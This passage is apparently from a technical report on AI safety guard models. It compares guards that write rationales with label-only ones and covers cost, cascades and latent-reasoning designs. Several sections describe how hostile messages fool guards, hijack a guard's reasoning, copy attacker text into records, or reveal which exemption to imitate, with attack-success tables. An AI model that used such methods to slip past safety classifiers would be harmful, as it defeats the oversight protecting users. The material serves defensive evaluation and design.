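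A priority rule is needed because the database's categories overlap. One category is "Other violation of provider's terms and conditions", and its keywords include nudity and age-specific restrictions, which overlap with more specific categories. Ranucci and colleagues point out that anything a platform's terms prohibit is also a violation of those terms. A platform can therefore often choose between two accurate categories, and the counts depend partly on which one it prefers.

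Groups will also change over time. When the Commission revised its format in July 2025, it published a table matching old labels to new ones. The revision merged the separate keywords for disinformation, misinformation and foreign information manipulation into one. An analyst can still compare totals across the change by counting every older statement that had any of the three.

The category "Pornography or sexualized content" disappeared without a listed replacement. Keywords for nudity and adult sexual material remain, but they are optional and platforms seldom fill them in, so an analyst can't reliably reconstruct the trend. An operator that has kept the guard's original category names can regroup and recount its old records.

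A new version of the guard can also disrupt the counts. If it starts writing "posthumous impersonation" where the old version wrote "impersonating a dead relative", the count for the old name will fall and the count for the new one will rise, even if users are asking for the same things. Running both versions on the same few hundred messages before the switch shows which names to add to the table.

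## Protecting the explanation from attack

An attacker controls the message that a guard reads. A label-only guard outputs one value from a fixed set, while a guard that explains itself also writes text that depends on the message. Reviewers or other programs may then read that text.

| What a hostile message could affect | Label-only guard | Guard that writes a rationale |
|---|---|---|
| The verdict | Directly | Directly, and through the reasoning if that comes first |
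| A reviewer's opinion | Through a wrong label | Through a wrong label and an argument for it |
| Another system that reads the output | One value from a fixed list | Any words the guard copies from the message |
| The cost of a check | Hardly at all | By drawing out a longer rationale |
| What a blocked user learns | The category at most | Possibly the detail that decided the case |

### What each weakness involves

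A guard that writes its rationale first bases its verdict partly on that rationale, so a claim it takes from the message can affect the label. Liu, Tang and Tung (2026) found in *Reasoning Hijacking* that submitted content can shift the criteria a language model applies without changing its task. Defenses against injected commands may miss this. But reasoning can also help. *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models* (2025) describes a method that makes a model reason about which instructions have priority, and reports gains in instruction following and safety. A guard trained this way might notice when someone tries to redefine the rules through a message.

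Guards write false rationales even when nobody is attacking them, but an attacker can also try to cause one. The GPT-3 study of hateful tweets showed that a one-sided argument can sway readers, so a false rationale for a wrong "safe" label could persuade a reviewer in a way that the label alone could not. A false rationale can also undermine a correct block, because a reviewer who notices the error may restore a harmful message.

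Rationales often repeat part of the message. This is harmless when a person reads the rationale as plain text, but many companies also use language models to summarize logs or draft replies to appeals. Such a model may treat the attacker's words as part of a trusted record.

Long rationales are slow and expensive to generate. In the REALGUARD tests, Liu and colleagues measured 792 milliseconds per item for GuardReasoner-8B, which wrote about 285 tokens, and 68 milliseconds for a label-only guard of the same size. At GuardReasoner's rate of roughly 2.8 milliseconds per token, a message that led it to write a 2,000-token rationale would take about 5.6 seconds to check, and many such messages could delay everyone else's.

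Detailed reasons can also show a user where a rule stops applying. The audit record for the birthday text from a late wife contains the sentence "It doesn't repeat her own words, so A2 doesn't apply." This helps an honest user make an acceptable request, but it also shows someone trying to evade the rule which exemption to imitate.

### Giving the explanation to the protected model

Most guards either let a message through or block it. Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Guardian-as-an-Advisor*, propose a third option, in which the guard's explanation goes to the protected model as advice. Their 7-billion-parameter guard, GuardAdvisor, works as follows:

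1. It labels the user's prompt harmful or harmless and writes a short explanation. For a harmless prompt, it can also note that the text is garbled or that an honest answer would have to admit a limitation.
2. If the prompt is harmless and raises no such concern, the protected model receives it unchanged.
3. Otherwise, the protected model receives the prompt together with the explanation, and answers under its own usual rules.

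The design can avoid unnecessary refusals. In one of Huang and colleagues' examples, a blocking guard would have refused a user's creative request, but the advice leads the model to write a romantic but non-explicit version. The design also adds little time. The average response from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model took 2.7% longer when 0.1% of prompts were harmful, and 8.3% longer when 10% were.

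To measure how advice affected answers, the team compared GPT-4o-mini's responses with and without advice from each of three guards. A language model chose the better response in each pair.

| Guard that wrote the advice | Garbled prompts: advice won / lost | Honesty prompts: advice won / lost |
|---|---|---|
| GuardAdvisor | 63.1% / 34.3% | 68.8% / 28.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 46.1% / 52.2% | 64.0% / 33.6% |
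| GPT-4o | 39.5% / 59.1% | 54.5% / 44.1% |

GuardAdvisor's advice clearly helped, but GPT-4o's advice made answers to garbled prompts worse more often than better, even though GPT-4o classified prompts slightly more accurately than GuardAdvisor. The protected model evidently responds to the wording of the advice as well as the verdict. This makes the design useful, but it also gives an attacker who can influence the explanation a way to influence the protected model.

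These comparisons cover only harmless prompts. For harmful ones, Huang and colleagues offer a proof instead of a measurement:

R_advice ≤ R_block + β

- R_advice and R_block are the expected safety risks, from 0 to 1, when the system advises and when it blocks.
- β is an upper limit on how often the protected model gives an unsafe answer after the guard has warned it.

Suppose a guard catches 860 of 1,000 harmful requests. Blocking stops all 860. If the guard instead warns the protected model, and the model ignores 2% of the warnings, about 17 of those requests get harmful answers. Huang and colleagues argue that clear explanations make this share, β, tiny, partly because extra information can't hurt a model that uses it optimally. The results for GPT-4o's advice show that real models don't always use it optimally. An attacker who could change the explanation might also raise β, so an operator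 would have to measure it under attack.

GuardAdvisor has had some relevant training, since its data includes 50,000 adversarial prompts from a collection called WildJailbreak. But the team didn't test it on content designed to distort its advice, and mentions adversarial use only among the limitations. By the proof, if the system forces a refusal whenever the label is "harmful", β is zero and the system is as safe as one that blocks. An operator could therefore block prompts labelled harmful and keep the advice for those labelled harmless.

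Evidence from AI agents also favors caution. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* tested four agents with written predictions about the risks of their planned actions, used either as optional advice or as a gate that could stop an action.

| Change from no predictions, digital office tasks | Safety score | Task completion score |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | −3.4 to +2.6 points | −6.5 to +0.8 points |
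| Gate | +2.7 to +10.1 points | −8.4 to +0.1 points |

The gate improved safety for all four agents, while advice improved it for only two. Agents that consulted the advice changed their planned action about nine times in ten, but this rarely made them safer. The gate used 6.3 times as many tokens as an agent without predictions. It also helped less on simulated household tasks, where only one of the four agents completed more tasks with confirmed safety.

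### How well guards resist attacks

Removing the rationale doesn't make a guard safe from attack. Kang and colleagues attacked five of the strongest guards in their POLY-GUARD benchmark, using only harmful items that all five had already caught. They added text designed to mislead the guards to these items and counted how many each guard then passed as safe.

| Guard | Average share missed under attack | Lowest domain | Highest domain |
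|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 19.8% | 3.6% (finance) | 35.6% (EU privacy law) |
| GPT-4o used as a guard | 64.5% | 33.2% (finance) | 99.1% (EU privacy law) |
| Aegis Defensive | 67.7% | 42.0% (finance) | 89.2% (education) |
| MDJudge 2 | 77.6% | 52.9% (law) | 97.0% (code) |
| Granite Guardian 5B | 92.8% | 67.4% (EU AI Act) | 99.7% (education) |

WildGuard, which returns only labels, was by far the most robust. Accuracy without an attack predicted robustness poorly. Granite Guardian 5B had the highest F1 of all 19 guards on workplace rules but missed 99.3% of the workplace items under attack. The guards were more robust on severe harms. WildGuard missed almost nothing in the categories of practices that the EU AI Act bans outright, but missed more where the rules are less strict.

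Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten guards on 1,445 prompts and got a different ranking. Qwen3Guard-8B had the best overall accuracy, at 85.3%. It scored 91.0% on prompts from public benchmarks but only 33.8% on new ones. Judging from these figures, only about a tenth of the prompts were new, so the 33.8% could be off by about eight points either way, which is still far less than the 57-point drop. Granite Guardian's 5-billion-parameter model had the smallest gap, 6.5 points, although a model of the same name and size did worst in Kang and colleagues' test. A guard's robustness seems to depend heavily on which attacks the tester chooses.

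Attackers can also cause false alarms. Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026) showed in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* that fixed-label guards for images and text can be made to flag harmless pictures. A rationale could help the defender, because a reviewer who reads that a landscape photo contains violence will quickly suspect a fault, while a category code alone would give the reviewer less reason to check.

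#### Conflicting instructions

OpenAI tested whether gpt-oss-safeguard follows the operator's instructions when a user's message conflicts with them. It ran the same tests on the gpt-oss models it used to build gpt-oss-safeguard. Higher scores are better.

| Test | 120B base | 120B guard | 20B base | 20B guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the system instructions secret | 0.832 | 0.993 | 0.881 | 0.867 |
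| Resist an attempt to take over the task | 0.780 | 0.728 | 0.639 | 0.512 |
| Withhold a phrase, as the system message orders | 0.912 | 0.807 | 0.793 | 0.642 |
| Withhold a password, as the system message orders | 0.965 | 1.000 | 0.947 | 0.930 |
| Withhold a phrase, as the developer orders | 0.909 | 0.789 | 0.661 | 0.439 |
| Withhold a password, as the developer orders | 1.000 | 0.991 | 0.946 | 0.921 |

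The smaller guard did worse than its base model on all six tests, and the larger one did worse on four. (OpenAI's table for the last four tests labels the final column "120b", evidently by mistake.) OpenAI doesn't know why. Fine-tuning the models to apply policies may have weakened some of their earlier training on whose instructions to follow.

OpenAI ran these tests in chat, a use it doesn't recommend for the guard. A model in chat can take instructions from the user, though they rank below the operator's, whereas a guard classifying a message should take no instructions from it. The scores are therefore a warning sign, but they don't measure how often a hostile message changes a verdict. Kanwat (2026) did test classification, in *Fooling LLM Safety Guards into Judging the Wrong Text*, and misled all five guards, including gpt-oss-safeguard. Retraining one of the five cut the attack success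 rate from 75% to around 1%, but an attacker who adapted to the retrained guard still usually succeeded.

#### Guards with and without a written rationale

Liu and colleagues made the closest comparison between guards that write rationales and guards that don't, testing REALGUARD against GuardReasoner on 3,095 adversarial examples.

| F1 on adversarial examples | GuardReasoner | REALGUARD |
|---|---|---|
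| 1B | 92.01 | 89.22 |
| 3B | 93.97 | 94.05 |
| 8B | 93.64 | 92.60 |

REALGUARD leads by only 0.08 points at 3B, or a handful of examples, and that lead comes entirely from the WildJailbreak items. GuardReasoner leads by one to three points at the other two sizes. So leaving out the rationale didn't make the guard more robust here, and writing one may have helped a little.

But most of these examples come from WildJailbreak, a collection of attempts to fool chatbots, not to distort a guard's reasoning. The test therefore measures whether a guard can recognize a disguised request. Kang and colleagues did aim their attacks at guards, but none of the five guards was of the GuardReasoner type. None of these studies runs attacks aimed at guards on the same guard with and without its rationale, and none scores the rationales written under attack. It is still unknown whether rationales make a guard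 easier to fool overall.

### Defenses and what they cost

The basic precaution is to separate the content from the guard's instructions, for example by putting the policy in the system message and the content in its own marked field. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes markers, role labels and warnings as useful but not a hard security boundary, because the model still reads everything as one stream of text. Training a model to take instructions from only one channel gives stronger separation. According to *Prompt Control-Flow Integrity* (2026), this requires retraining and changes to the interface, which may be impractical for an operator who rents a closed model. Filtering out text that looks like an instruction is easier, but *ResumeShield* (2026) points out that attackers can evade a filter by paraphrasing. Users also often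 ask about suspicious messages they have received, so a guard has good reason to read such text.

Because separation can fail, the operator should also limit what the rationale can affect. A program can act on the label and leave the rationale in a log where people read it as plain text. If another model has to process the log, it can receive the labels and clause numbers without the free text. With these limits, the operator loses the benefits of a design like Guardian-as-an-Advisor and some convenience in summarizing cases.

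#### Scoring the verdict without the rationale

The operator can have the guard give its label immediately and write the rationale afterward, so that the rationale can't influence the decision. The NVIDIA and Apple results suggest that this order may reduce accuracy somewhat on unfamiliar policies but help at strict thresholds.

An operator could also run both modes and send a message to a person when the verdicts differ. If the two modes disagreed about as often as verdicts changed in Na's resampling test, people would have to review about 50,000 of every million messages. Na's label-only LeanGuard costs about a hundredth as much to run as a reasoning guard, so an operator could use a separate guard like it for the second verdict, though a message that fools both guards would still get through.

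#### A strict format and a length limit

Young found that two guards sometimes wrote harmful content instead of a verdict. A program can keep such output from reaching anyone by accepting only fixed fields, such as one verdict, one clause number that exists in the policy, quoted evidence and a short rationale. Gpt-oss-safeguard supports Structured Outputs, which makes a model follow a format the developer specifies.

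The operator has to decide what happens when the guard's output doesn't fit the required format. If the system allows the message, attackers can get past the guard by breaking the format. If it blocks the message, some harmless users get refusals. A reasonable compromise is to retry once in label-only mode and, if that fails, send the case to a person, but this adds delay.

An output can have a valid format even when its label and explanation contradict each other. Huang and colleagues give an example that labels a request harmless, then explains that the request is for bars that skip legal age checks. During training, a keyword-based reward accepted this output because it contained the right label. They switched to a language model that checked whether the label and explanation agreed, which catches more errors but takes more compute.

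Liu and colleagues cap each of REALGUARD's explanations at 256 tokens. A cap works best when the label comes first, because cutting the text short then affects only the explanation. If the guard writes the explanation first, it may reach the limit before giving a label, leaving the system with no decision. The operator can reserve space by stopping the explanation early and requesting the label, but the interruption may make the label less reliable. Training the guard on short explanations avoids this but makes it somewhat less accurate on new policies.

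#### Quoted evidence

A guard can support its verdict with exact quotations, which a program can search for in the message. ARBITER and LR-GUARD both return such quotations. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* reports that LR-GUARD identified them better in six of nine tests, even though it doesn't write out its reasoning.

Checking quotations catches invented evidence but not a misreading of real words. For example, "from my late wife" appears in the request even if the guard misreads it. Some harmful requests, such as one for the full text of a novel, contain no phrase that reveals the harm. Requiring a quotation in every case would push the guard to quote something irrelevant, so the format needs an entry for harm that depends on the whole message.

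Quoting a message also copies the attacker's own words into the record. It is safer to store the positions of the phrase's first and last characters. The review screen can then highlight the phrase in the stored message, while any program that reads the record receives only two numbers. This requires the operator to keep the original message unchanged for as long as the record might be needed.

#### Different reasons for users and auditors

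The user whose birthday text the guard blocked could receive this explanation: "This asks for a new message in the voice of someone who has died, which rule V1 doesn't allow. You can appeal." The auditor's version would add the score, the threshold, the quoted words and the reason exemption A2 didn't apply. A program can assemble the user's version from sentences written in advance for each clause, so the user never sees text the guard generated.

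Shorter reasons make honest mistakes harder to correct. The user might have been happy with a card that quoted the late wife's own letters, but wouldn't learn from a shorter reason that the policy permits one. Fixed sentences can also be too generic to satisfy a law that requires a specific explanation, which limits how far an operator covered by the Digital Services Act can shorten its reasons. One solution is to publish the exemptions and keep scores and thresholds private. Hiding the exemptions gives limited protection, since a persistent user can find them by trial and error.

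### Testing verdicts and rationales separately

A guard can keep its accuracy under attack while its explanations get worse, so a robustness test needs to score the two separately.

1. Collect harmful and harmless messages that the guard hasn't seen. Young's results for new prompts show why a public benchmark isn't enough.
2. Have an authorized security team prepare a hostile version of each message. A person should confirm that the correct verdict is still the same.
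3. Run both versions with the rationale on and off, keeping the threshold fixed. Count a missing verdict or a broken format as a separate kind of failure, and record the length of each output.
4. Score the verdicts by misses and false alarms. Attacks that hide harm and attacks that make harmless content look harmful need separate results.
5. Score the rationales without showing the scorer the guard's verdict. The scorer marks each one for claims that the message doesn't support, for the wrong target or type of harm, and for misuse of the policy. Wang and colleagues' meme study supplies the first two kinds of error, and Wang and colleagues at ConsisGuard treat the correct application of the policy as a requirement of its own.

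People should score at least a sample of the rationales. A language model used as a judge reads the same hostile messages as the guard, so the attack could mislead both.

The results might look like this for 1,000 messages (the numbers are invented):

| Result | Original messages | Hostile versions |
|---|---|---|
| Right verdict, sound rationale | 860 | 700 |
| Right verdict, unsound rationale | 60 | 170 |
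| Wrong verdict, sound rationale | 10 | 10 |
| Wrong verdict, unsound rationale | 70 | 120 |

Verdict errors rise from 80 (8%) to 130 (13%), and rationale errors rise from 130 (13%) to 290 (29%). If a report gave only accuracy, readers would see a modest decline and miss that more than a quarter of the explanations are now unsound. The ten cases with a sound rationale and a wrong verdict are worth reading individually, because the guard described the message correctly and then gave a label that didn't follow from that description.

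The 120 cases in the last row are the most dangerous for human review, so the tester should also measure how often reviewers accept those wrong verdicts with and without the rationale.

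## Combining labels and explanations in a running system

An operator can use different kinds of guard for different messages, giving most traffic a quick label and generating written reasons only where they might change the decision or where somebody will read them. Four arrangements do this.

| Arrangement | When the reasons appear | Whether they can affect the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Cascade | Before the reply, for uncertain or sensitive messages | Yes, on those messages |
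| Classification-first guard | After the label, on request | No |
| Internal reasoning with a separate explainer | After the label, on request | No |
| Delayed review | After the user has the reply | Only on what happens next |

### Passing uncertain cases to a reasoning guard

A cascade puts a fast label-only guard in front of a slower one that reasons:

1. The fast guard scores every message.
2. The system blocks messages above an upper threshold and passes those below a lower one.
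3. Messages between the thresholds go to the reasoning guard, which writes a rationale and then a verdict.
4. If the reasoning guard can't settle the case either, a person decides.

The fast guard can be very small. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) describes a three-stage system in which a text filter runs first, a classifier on an ordinary processor runs second, and only unresolved prompts reach a model on a graphics chip. On one dataset, two of the classifiers tested shared only 23% of their errors. A second model can therefore correct many of the first one's mistakes, but only on prompts that the system passes on because the first model had low confidence.

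That condition limits the whole arrangement. The share of harmful messages a cascade catches is

recall = b + e × r

where b is the share of harmful messages that the fast guard blocks, e is the share it escalates, and r is the share of those that the reasoning guard catches. With 60% blocked, 32% escalated and 90% of those caught, recall is about 89%. Even a perfect reasoning guard couldn't raise it above 92%, because the fast guard has already passed the other 8%. Lowering the bottom threshold raises that ceiling and sends more traffic to the slow model.

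OpenAI selects messages by topic instead of uncertainty. In areas such as biology and self-harm, small classifiers tuned for high recall pick out content on the topic. Safety Reasoner, the internal counterpart of gpt-oss-safeguard, then reviews it. Recognizing that a message is about pathogens is easier than judging whether it is dangerous, but harmless questions about pathogens also go to the slow model. In October 2025, OpenAI reported that safety reasoning had taken up to 16% of total compute in some recent launches.

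Other large developers use a first stage that needs even less computation, a linear probe on internal states the protected model already computes. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a system for Claude in which the probe decides which exchanges go to a second classifier. According to *Exstill* (2026), Google's version for Gemini passes about 8% of traffic to the Gemini 2.5 Flash model and does better than Flash alone at roughly a fiftieth of the cost. Those two figures are hard to reconcile, because calling Flash on 8% of messages should cost about a twelfth as much as calling it on all of them. Either the escalated messages are unusually short or the figures come from different settings.

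An operator who rents a closed model can't read its internal states, so they need a separate fast guard. Two candidates are Na's LeanGuard and the 0.6-billion-parameter version of *YuFeng-XGuard*, which averages 82.5 F1 on prompts, compared with 82.8 for the 8-billion-parameter version. But the smaller version can't take new written rules.

### Labeling first and explaining on request

A classification-first guard does both jobs with one model, which writes an explanation only if someone asks. *ThinkGuard* trains its guard on this as a conversation with two rounds, one for the label and any violated categories and one for a critique. The training loss is the sum of a loss on the label and a loss on the critique:

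L = L_label + L_critique

ThinkGuard writes its critique after the verdict, so the critique can't affect that verdict, but learning to write critiques may still improve the labels. ThinkGuard averaged 74.8 F1 on four benchmarks, compared with 72.3 for the same base model trained on labels alone. The gain came from ToxicChat (7.5 points) and WildGuardMix (4.9 points). ThinkGuard scored 1.4 points lower on BeaverTails, the dataset both versions trained on. Learning to write critiques may therefore have helped it transfer to other datasets, but a single comparison is weak evidence for that.

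Alibaba's team tested whether putting the label before the explanation reduces accuracy. They trained one model on two million examples and ran it in both orders. They then added reinforcement learning that rewarded correct verdicts and categories, and ran the model in both orders again. The figures are simple averages over the team's eight groups of tests.

| Average F1 | Label first | Explanation first |
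|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 79.3 | 78.0 |
| With reinforcement learning added | 79.7 | 80.2 |

After ordinary fine-tuning, the label-first order did better in all eight groups. Reinforcement learning taught the model to use its explanations better, but most of the resulting half-point lead came from one group, the multilingual prompts. The team left reinforcement learning out of the released guard because it barely helped the fast mode.

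An operator therefore gives up little accuracy by asking for the label first. But an explanation written after the label can't correct that label, and the operator has no assurance that the explanation describes how the guard reached its verdict. To generate an explanation for an appeal that arrives weeks later, the operator also needs the original message, the policy and the same version of the model.

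### Reasoning in internal states

REALGUARD and LR-GUARD are designed to keep some computation before the verdict without the delay of generating prose, but their methods are quite different.

#### How REALGUARD learns to stop writing

REALGUARD starts as a trained GuardReasoner, whose rationales have separate parts for the request, the refusal and the response. Liu and colleagues replace these parts, one at a time, with an internal state, a list of numbers that the guard would normally use to choose its next word. The guard feeds this state back in as input instead.

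| Stage | Passes over the data | Request | Refusal | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | State | Prose | Prose |
| 2 | 2 | State | State | Prose |
| 3 | 6 | State | State | State |

The loss covers the remaining prose, a marker that ends the reasoning, and the labels. The guard's states have no training target of their own, so they improve only because better states make the text and labels after them easier to predict.

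The audit decoder, a separate model with 1 billion parameters, learns to write explanations from these states and the conversation. Its training targets are GuardReasoner's rationales, which a larger model has cut down to the sentences needed for each label. Liu and colleagues block the decoder's errors from changing the guard, so an operator could retrain the decoder without altering any verdicts. But this also means the guard isn't trained to keep its states easy to explain.

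After each update in use, the guard computes the probability p of the marker that ends the reasoning. It stops as soon as p exceeds 0.7, or after six updates, and gives its labels. For example, if p is 0.40 after one update and 0.75 after two, the guard stops after two.

The 8B guard averages 1.61 updates, ranging from about 1.0 on XSTest to 3.1 on SimpleSafetyTests. The number of updates doesn't track difficulty very well. When the 3B guard was tested with fixed numbers of updates, one was enough for SimpleSafetyTests, yet it averaged 4.1 there when it determined the number itself. Each update takes little compute, so the waste is small, but the number of updates is a poor guide to which cases a person should check.

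Training the 8B version takes about 120 GPU-hours, in addition to training the GuardReasoner it starts from.

#### How LR-GUARD reconstructs a trace

LR-GUARD, released in October 2026 and described in *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction*, learns from ARBITER, the guard that writes arguments for both sides before deciding. LR-GUARD replaces those arguments with 32 learned slots placed after the user's prompt. Eight represent the case that the prompt is safe, eight the case that it is unsafe, and sixteen the comparison. LR-GUARD processes all 32 slots in a single pass, whereas REALGUARD computes its states one after another.

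The underlying Llama model stays frozen, and two small sets of added weights, called adapters, share it. One produces the verdict. The other reconstructs the reasoning when an auditor asks:

1. The system takes the stored results of the verdict pass, up to the end of the slots for the argument the auditor wants.
2. It switches to the reconstruction adapter and adds a token that specifies the argument.
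3. The adapter writes that argument in prose.

When LR-GUARD runs, the explanation text does not feed back into the verdict. During training, however, errors in reconstructing that text also update the slots and the verdict adapter. This pushes LR-GUARD to keep information that an explanation needs, which REALGUARD's design does not do.

| Milliseconds per prompt on an H100 chip | One prompt at a time | 50 at a time |
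|---|---|---|
| ARBITER, with written reasoning | 9,821 | 664 |
| LR-GUARD, verdict only | 70 | 25 |
| LR-GUARD, verdict and evidence phrases | 505 | 61 |
| LR-GUARD, with all of the above and a reconstructed trace | 2,800 | 145 |

When prompts arrive one at a time, adding even short evidence quotations and the structured output around them makes LR-GUARD about seven times slower than when it returns only a verdict.

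One annotator compared 100 reconstructed traces with ARBITER's originals. All three parts of the trace kept their meaning in 72 cases, and the conclusion matched LR-GUARD's own verdict in 85. An auditor would therefore find that about one trace in seven supports the opposite decision. This may be partly because the adapter learns to reproduce ARBITER's text even where ARBITER was wrong. The developers reduce ARBITER's influence on the verdict in those cases, but they don't describe a similar filter for the traces.

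They also swapped the slots' internal states between prompts. States from a prompt with the opposite label generally lowered the guard's confidence in the right answer, so the slots do affect the verdict. The written explanation may still not describe accurately what the slots contain, because the adapter learned to write what ARBITER would have written, and ARBITER didn't make the decision.

### Reviewing after the reply has gone out

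OpenAI sometimes runs Safety Reasoner asynchronously, meaning that the user doesn't wait for it. The steps are:

1. A fast guard checks the message, and the user gets the reply.
2. The conversation joins a queue for the reasoning guard.
3. The reasoning guard reads it with the current policy and writes a verdict and reasons.
4. If it finds a violation, the system removes the reply, stops the conversation or alerts a person.

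Written reasoning takes much less computing time per message when review is delayed, because the guard can process messages in large groups. ARBITER's time per prompt falls from 9.8 seconds to 0.66 when it handles 50 at once. At that rate, one chip could review about 130,000 prompts a day. A service with a million messages a day would need about eight chips to review everything, but one chip could review a 2% sample in less than four hours.

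Delayed review catches a harmful reply only after it has reached the user. Stopping harassment that builds up over a long conversation is still worthwhile, even ten minutes late. But delayed review may be useless against instructions that someone can copy once and keep, or an agent that has already sent a payment. Operators should rely on it to stop only the harms they can still interrupt, and use it elsewhere to find out what the fast guard is missing.

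### What the explanations cost

Liu and colleagues timed four guards with 8 billion parameters in batches of eight.

| Guard | Label | Extra time for an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| GuardReasoner | 792 ms | None, since it writes its reasons first |
| YuFeng-XGuard | 33.80 ms | 1,158.76 ms |
| ThinkGuard | 37.51 ms | 1,453.08 ms |
| REALGUARD | 56.83 ms | 245.17 ms |

If the operator explains a share p of the items, the average time per item is

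average = label time + p × explanation time

With 2% explained, YuFeng-XGuard takes 33.80 + 0.02 × 1,158.76, or about 57 milliseconds.

| Share explained | YuFeng-XGuard | ThinkGuard | REALGUARD | GuardReasoner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 34 ms | 38 ms | 57 ms | 792 ms |
| 2% | 57 ms | 67 ms | 62 ms | 792 ms |
| 5% | 92 ms | 110 ms | 69 ms | 792 ms |
| 65% | 787 ms | 982 ms | 216 ms | 792 ms |
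| 100% | 1,193 ms | 1,491 ms | 302 ms | 792 ms |

YuFeng-XGuard uses less computing time on average than REALGUARD until the operator explains about 2.5% of items. It uses more than GuardReasoner once that share passes (792 − 33.80) / 1,158.76, or about 65%. ThinkGuard exceeds GuardReasoner from 52%, and REALGUARD never does. Users wait only for the label unless the system has to show them the explanation immediately.

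The 65% figure is uncertain because it depends on a speed difference that may come from the software or settings. In these tests, YuFeng-XGuard took 4.9 milliseconds per token of explanation and GuardReasoner took 2.8, although the two models are the same size. At GuardReasoner's speed per token, YuFeng-XGuard would take about 686 milliseconds even if it explained everything, so it would always take less time than GuardReasoner. REALGUARD's figure is low partly because its decoder is smaller and partly because its explanations are shorter, at 122 tokens against 235 for YuFeng-XGuard.

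Measured times for similar guards also differ a lot between papers. The LR-GUARD paper lists an 8B guard called LatentGuard at 89 milliseconds. LatentGuard is apparently an earlier version of REALGUARD, since it has the same developers and the same scores on two benchmarks.

A legal duty to explain usually applies to blocked messages, which are a small share of traffic. In the opening example, the guard flagged 489 of 10,000 messages, or 4.9%. Explaining every flagged message would bring the average time per message to about 90 milliseconds for YuFeng-XGuard and about 69 for REALGUARD. Another option is to use YuFeng-XGuard for labels and run GuardReasoner on everything it flags, which averages about 73 milliseconds. The rationale then comes before the final verdict and can overturn a false alarm. However, each flagged message takes about 0.83 seconds in total, and GuardReasoner can't catch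 harmful messages that YuFeng-XGuard passed.

### Choosing an arrangement

| Situation | Where to start | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| High traffic | Label everything cheaply; send the uncertain few percent to a reasoning guard | Harmful messages that the fast guard passes with confidence |
| Frequent rule changes | A broad topic filter, then a policy-conditioned guard | A new rule may cover topics that the filter ignores |
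| Legal duty to explain | Run a reasoning guard on every proposed block, and save its reasons and the clause | Slower blocks; the reasons may still be unfaithful |
| Few labeled examples | A policy-conditioned reasoning guard, with people checking a sample | High cost per message until a classifier can take over |
| Hostile users | Two different guards, either of which can block, plus delayed review | More false alarms |

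A moderation model can sometimes apply changed rules without writing out its reasoning. In Alibaba's test of newly added marketplace rules, *YuFeng-XGuard* scored 0.91 F1 without writing reasons first, against 0.77 for gpt-oss-safeguard-20b. *YuFeng-XGuard* did worse when the new rules widened or narrowed existing categories, with an F1 of 0.75 and a precision of 0.65, so about a third of its flags were wrong. Alibaba's team built both tests, and the model's training included the same kinds of rule change. Operators who mostly adjust existing rules should test those edits especially carefully.

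The reasoning guard can be a temporary measure while examples are scarce, since OpenAI found that a well-trained classifier can still outperform it. People can check the reasoning guard's verdicts and use the corrected cases to train a faster guard. Training on unchecked verdicts would pass the reasoning guard's mistakes to the new guard.

A cascade alone is risky against hostile users, because an attacker only has to make the fast guard confidently wrong. If either of two guards can block, fooling the fast one is not enough, but both have to run on everything. The output still needs the precautions that keep an attacker's words from reaching other programs.

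Many operators will face several of these situations at once. For example, a marketplace with heavy traffic and a duty to explain its decisions could label every listing, run a reasoning guard on the proposed removals, and review a small random sample of the rest overnight.

### Signals to watch after launch

OpenAI often starts a new model with strict policies and adjusts them as it learns about the risks in production. An operator can do the same if it tracks the right figures from the first day.

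| Signal | What a change may mean |
|---|---|
| Harmful messages in a random sample of passed traffic | The fast guard is missing something that escalation figures can't reveal |
| Share of messages escalated | Users have moved to new topics, or someone is trying to overload the slow guard |
| How often the reasoning guard overturns the fast one | Near zero, the second stage adds little; if it is high, the thresholds are probably wrong |
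| Explanations that contradict the verdict or misquote the message | A model update has damaged the explainer |
| Successful appeals, counted by policy clause | One clause is vague or the guard misreads it |
| Share of items explained | Costs have drifted from the estimate |
| Age of the oldest item awaiting delayed review | Interventions are coming too late to help |
| Delay for the slowest 1% of messages | Escalated users are waiting too long, even if the average looks fine |

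The operator should measure delays on the live service, because the models' computation may account for only part of them. *COGNIT-Guard* (2026) reports that its cascade takes 14.27 milliseconds per message counting only the models' computation, and an average of 41.63 milliseconds on a running server. The second figure is almost three times the first, though the comparison isn't exact because the server used a slightly different threshold.
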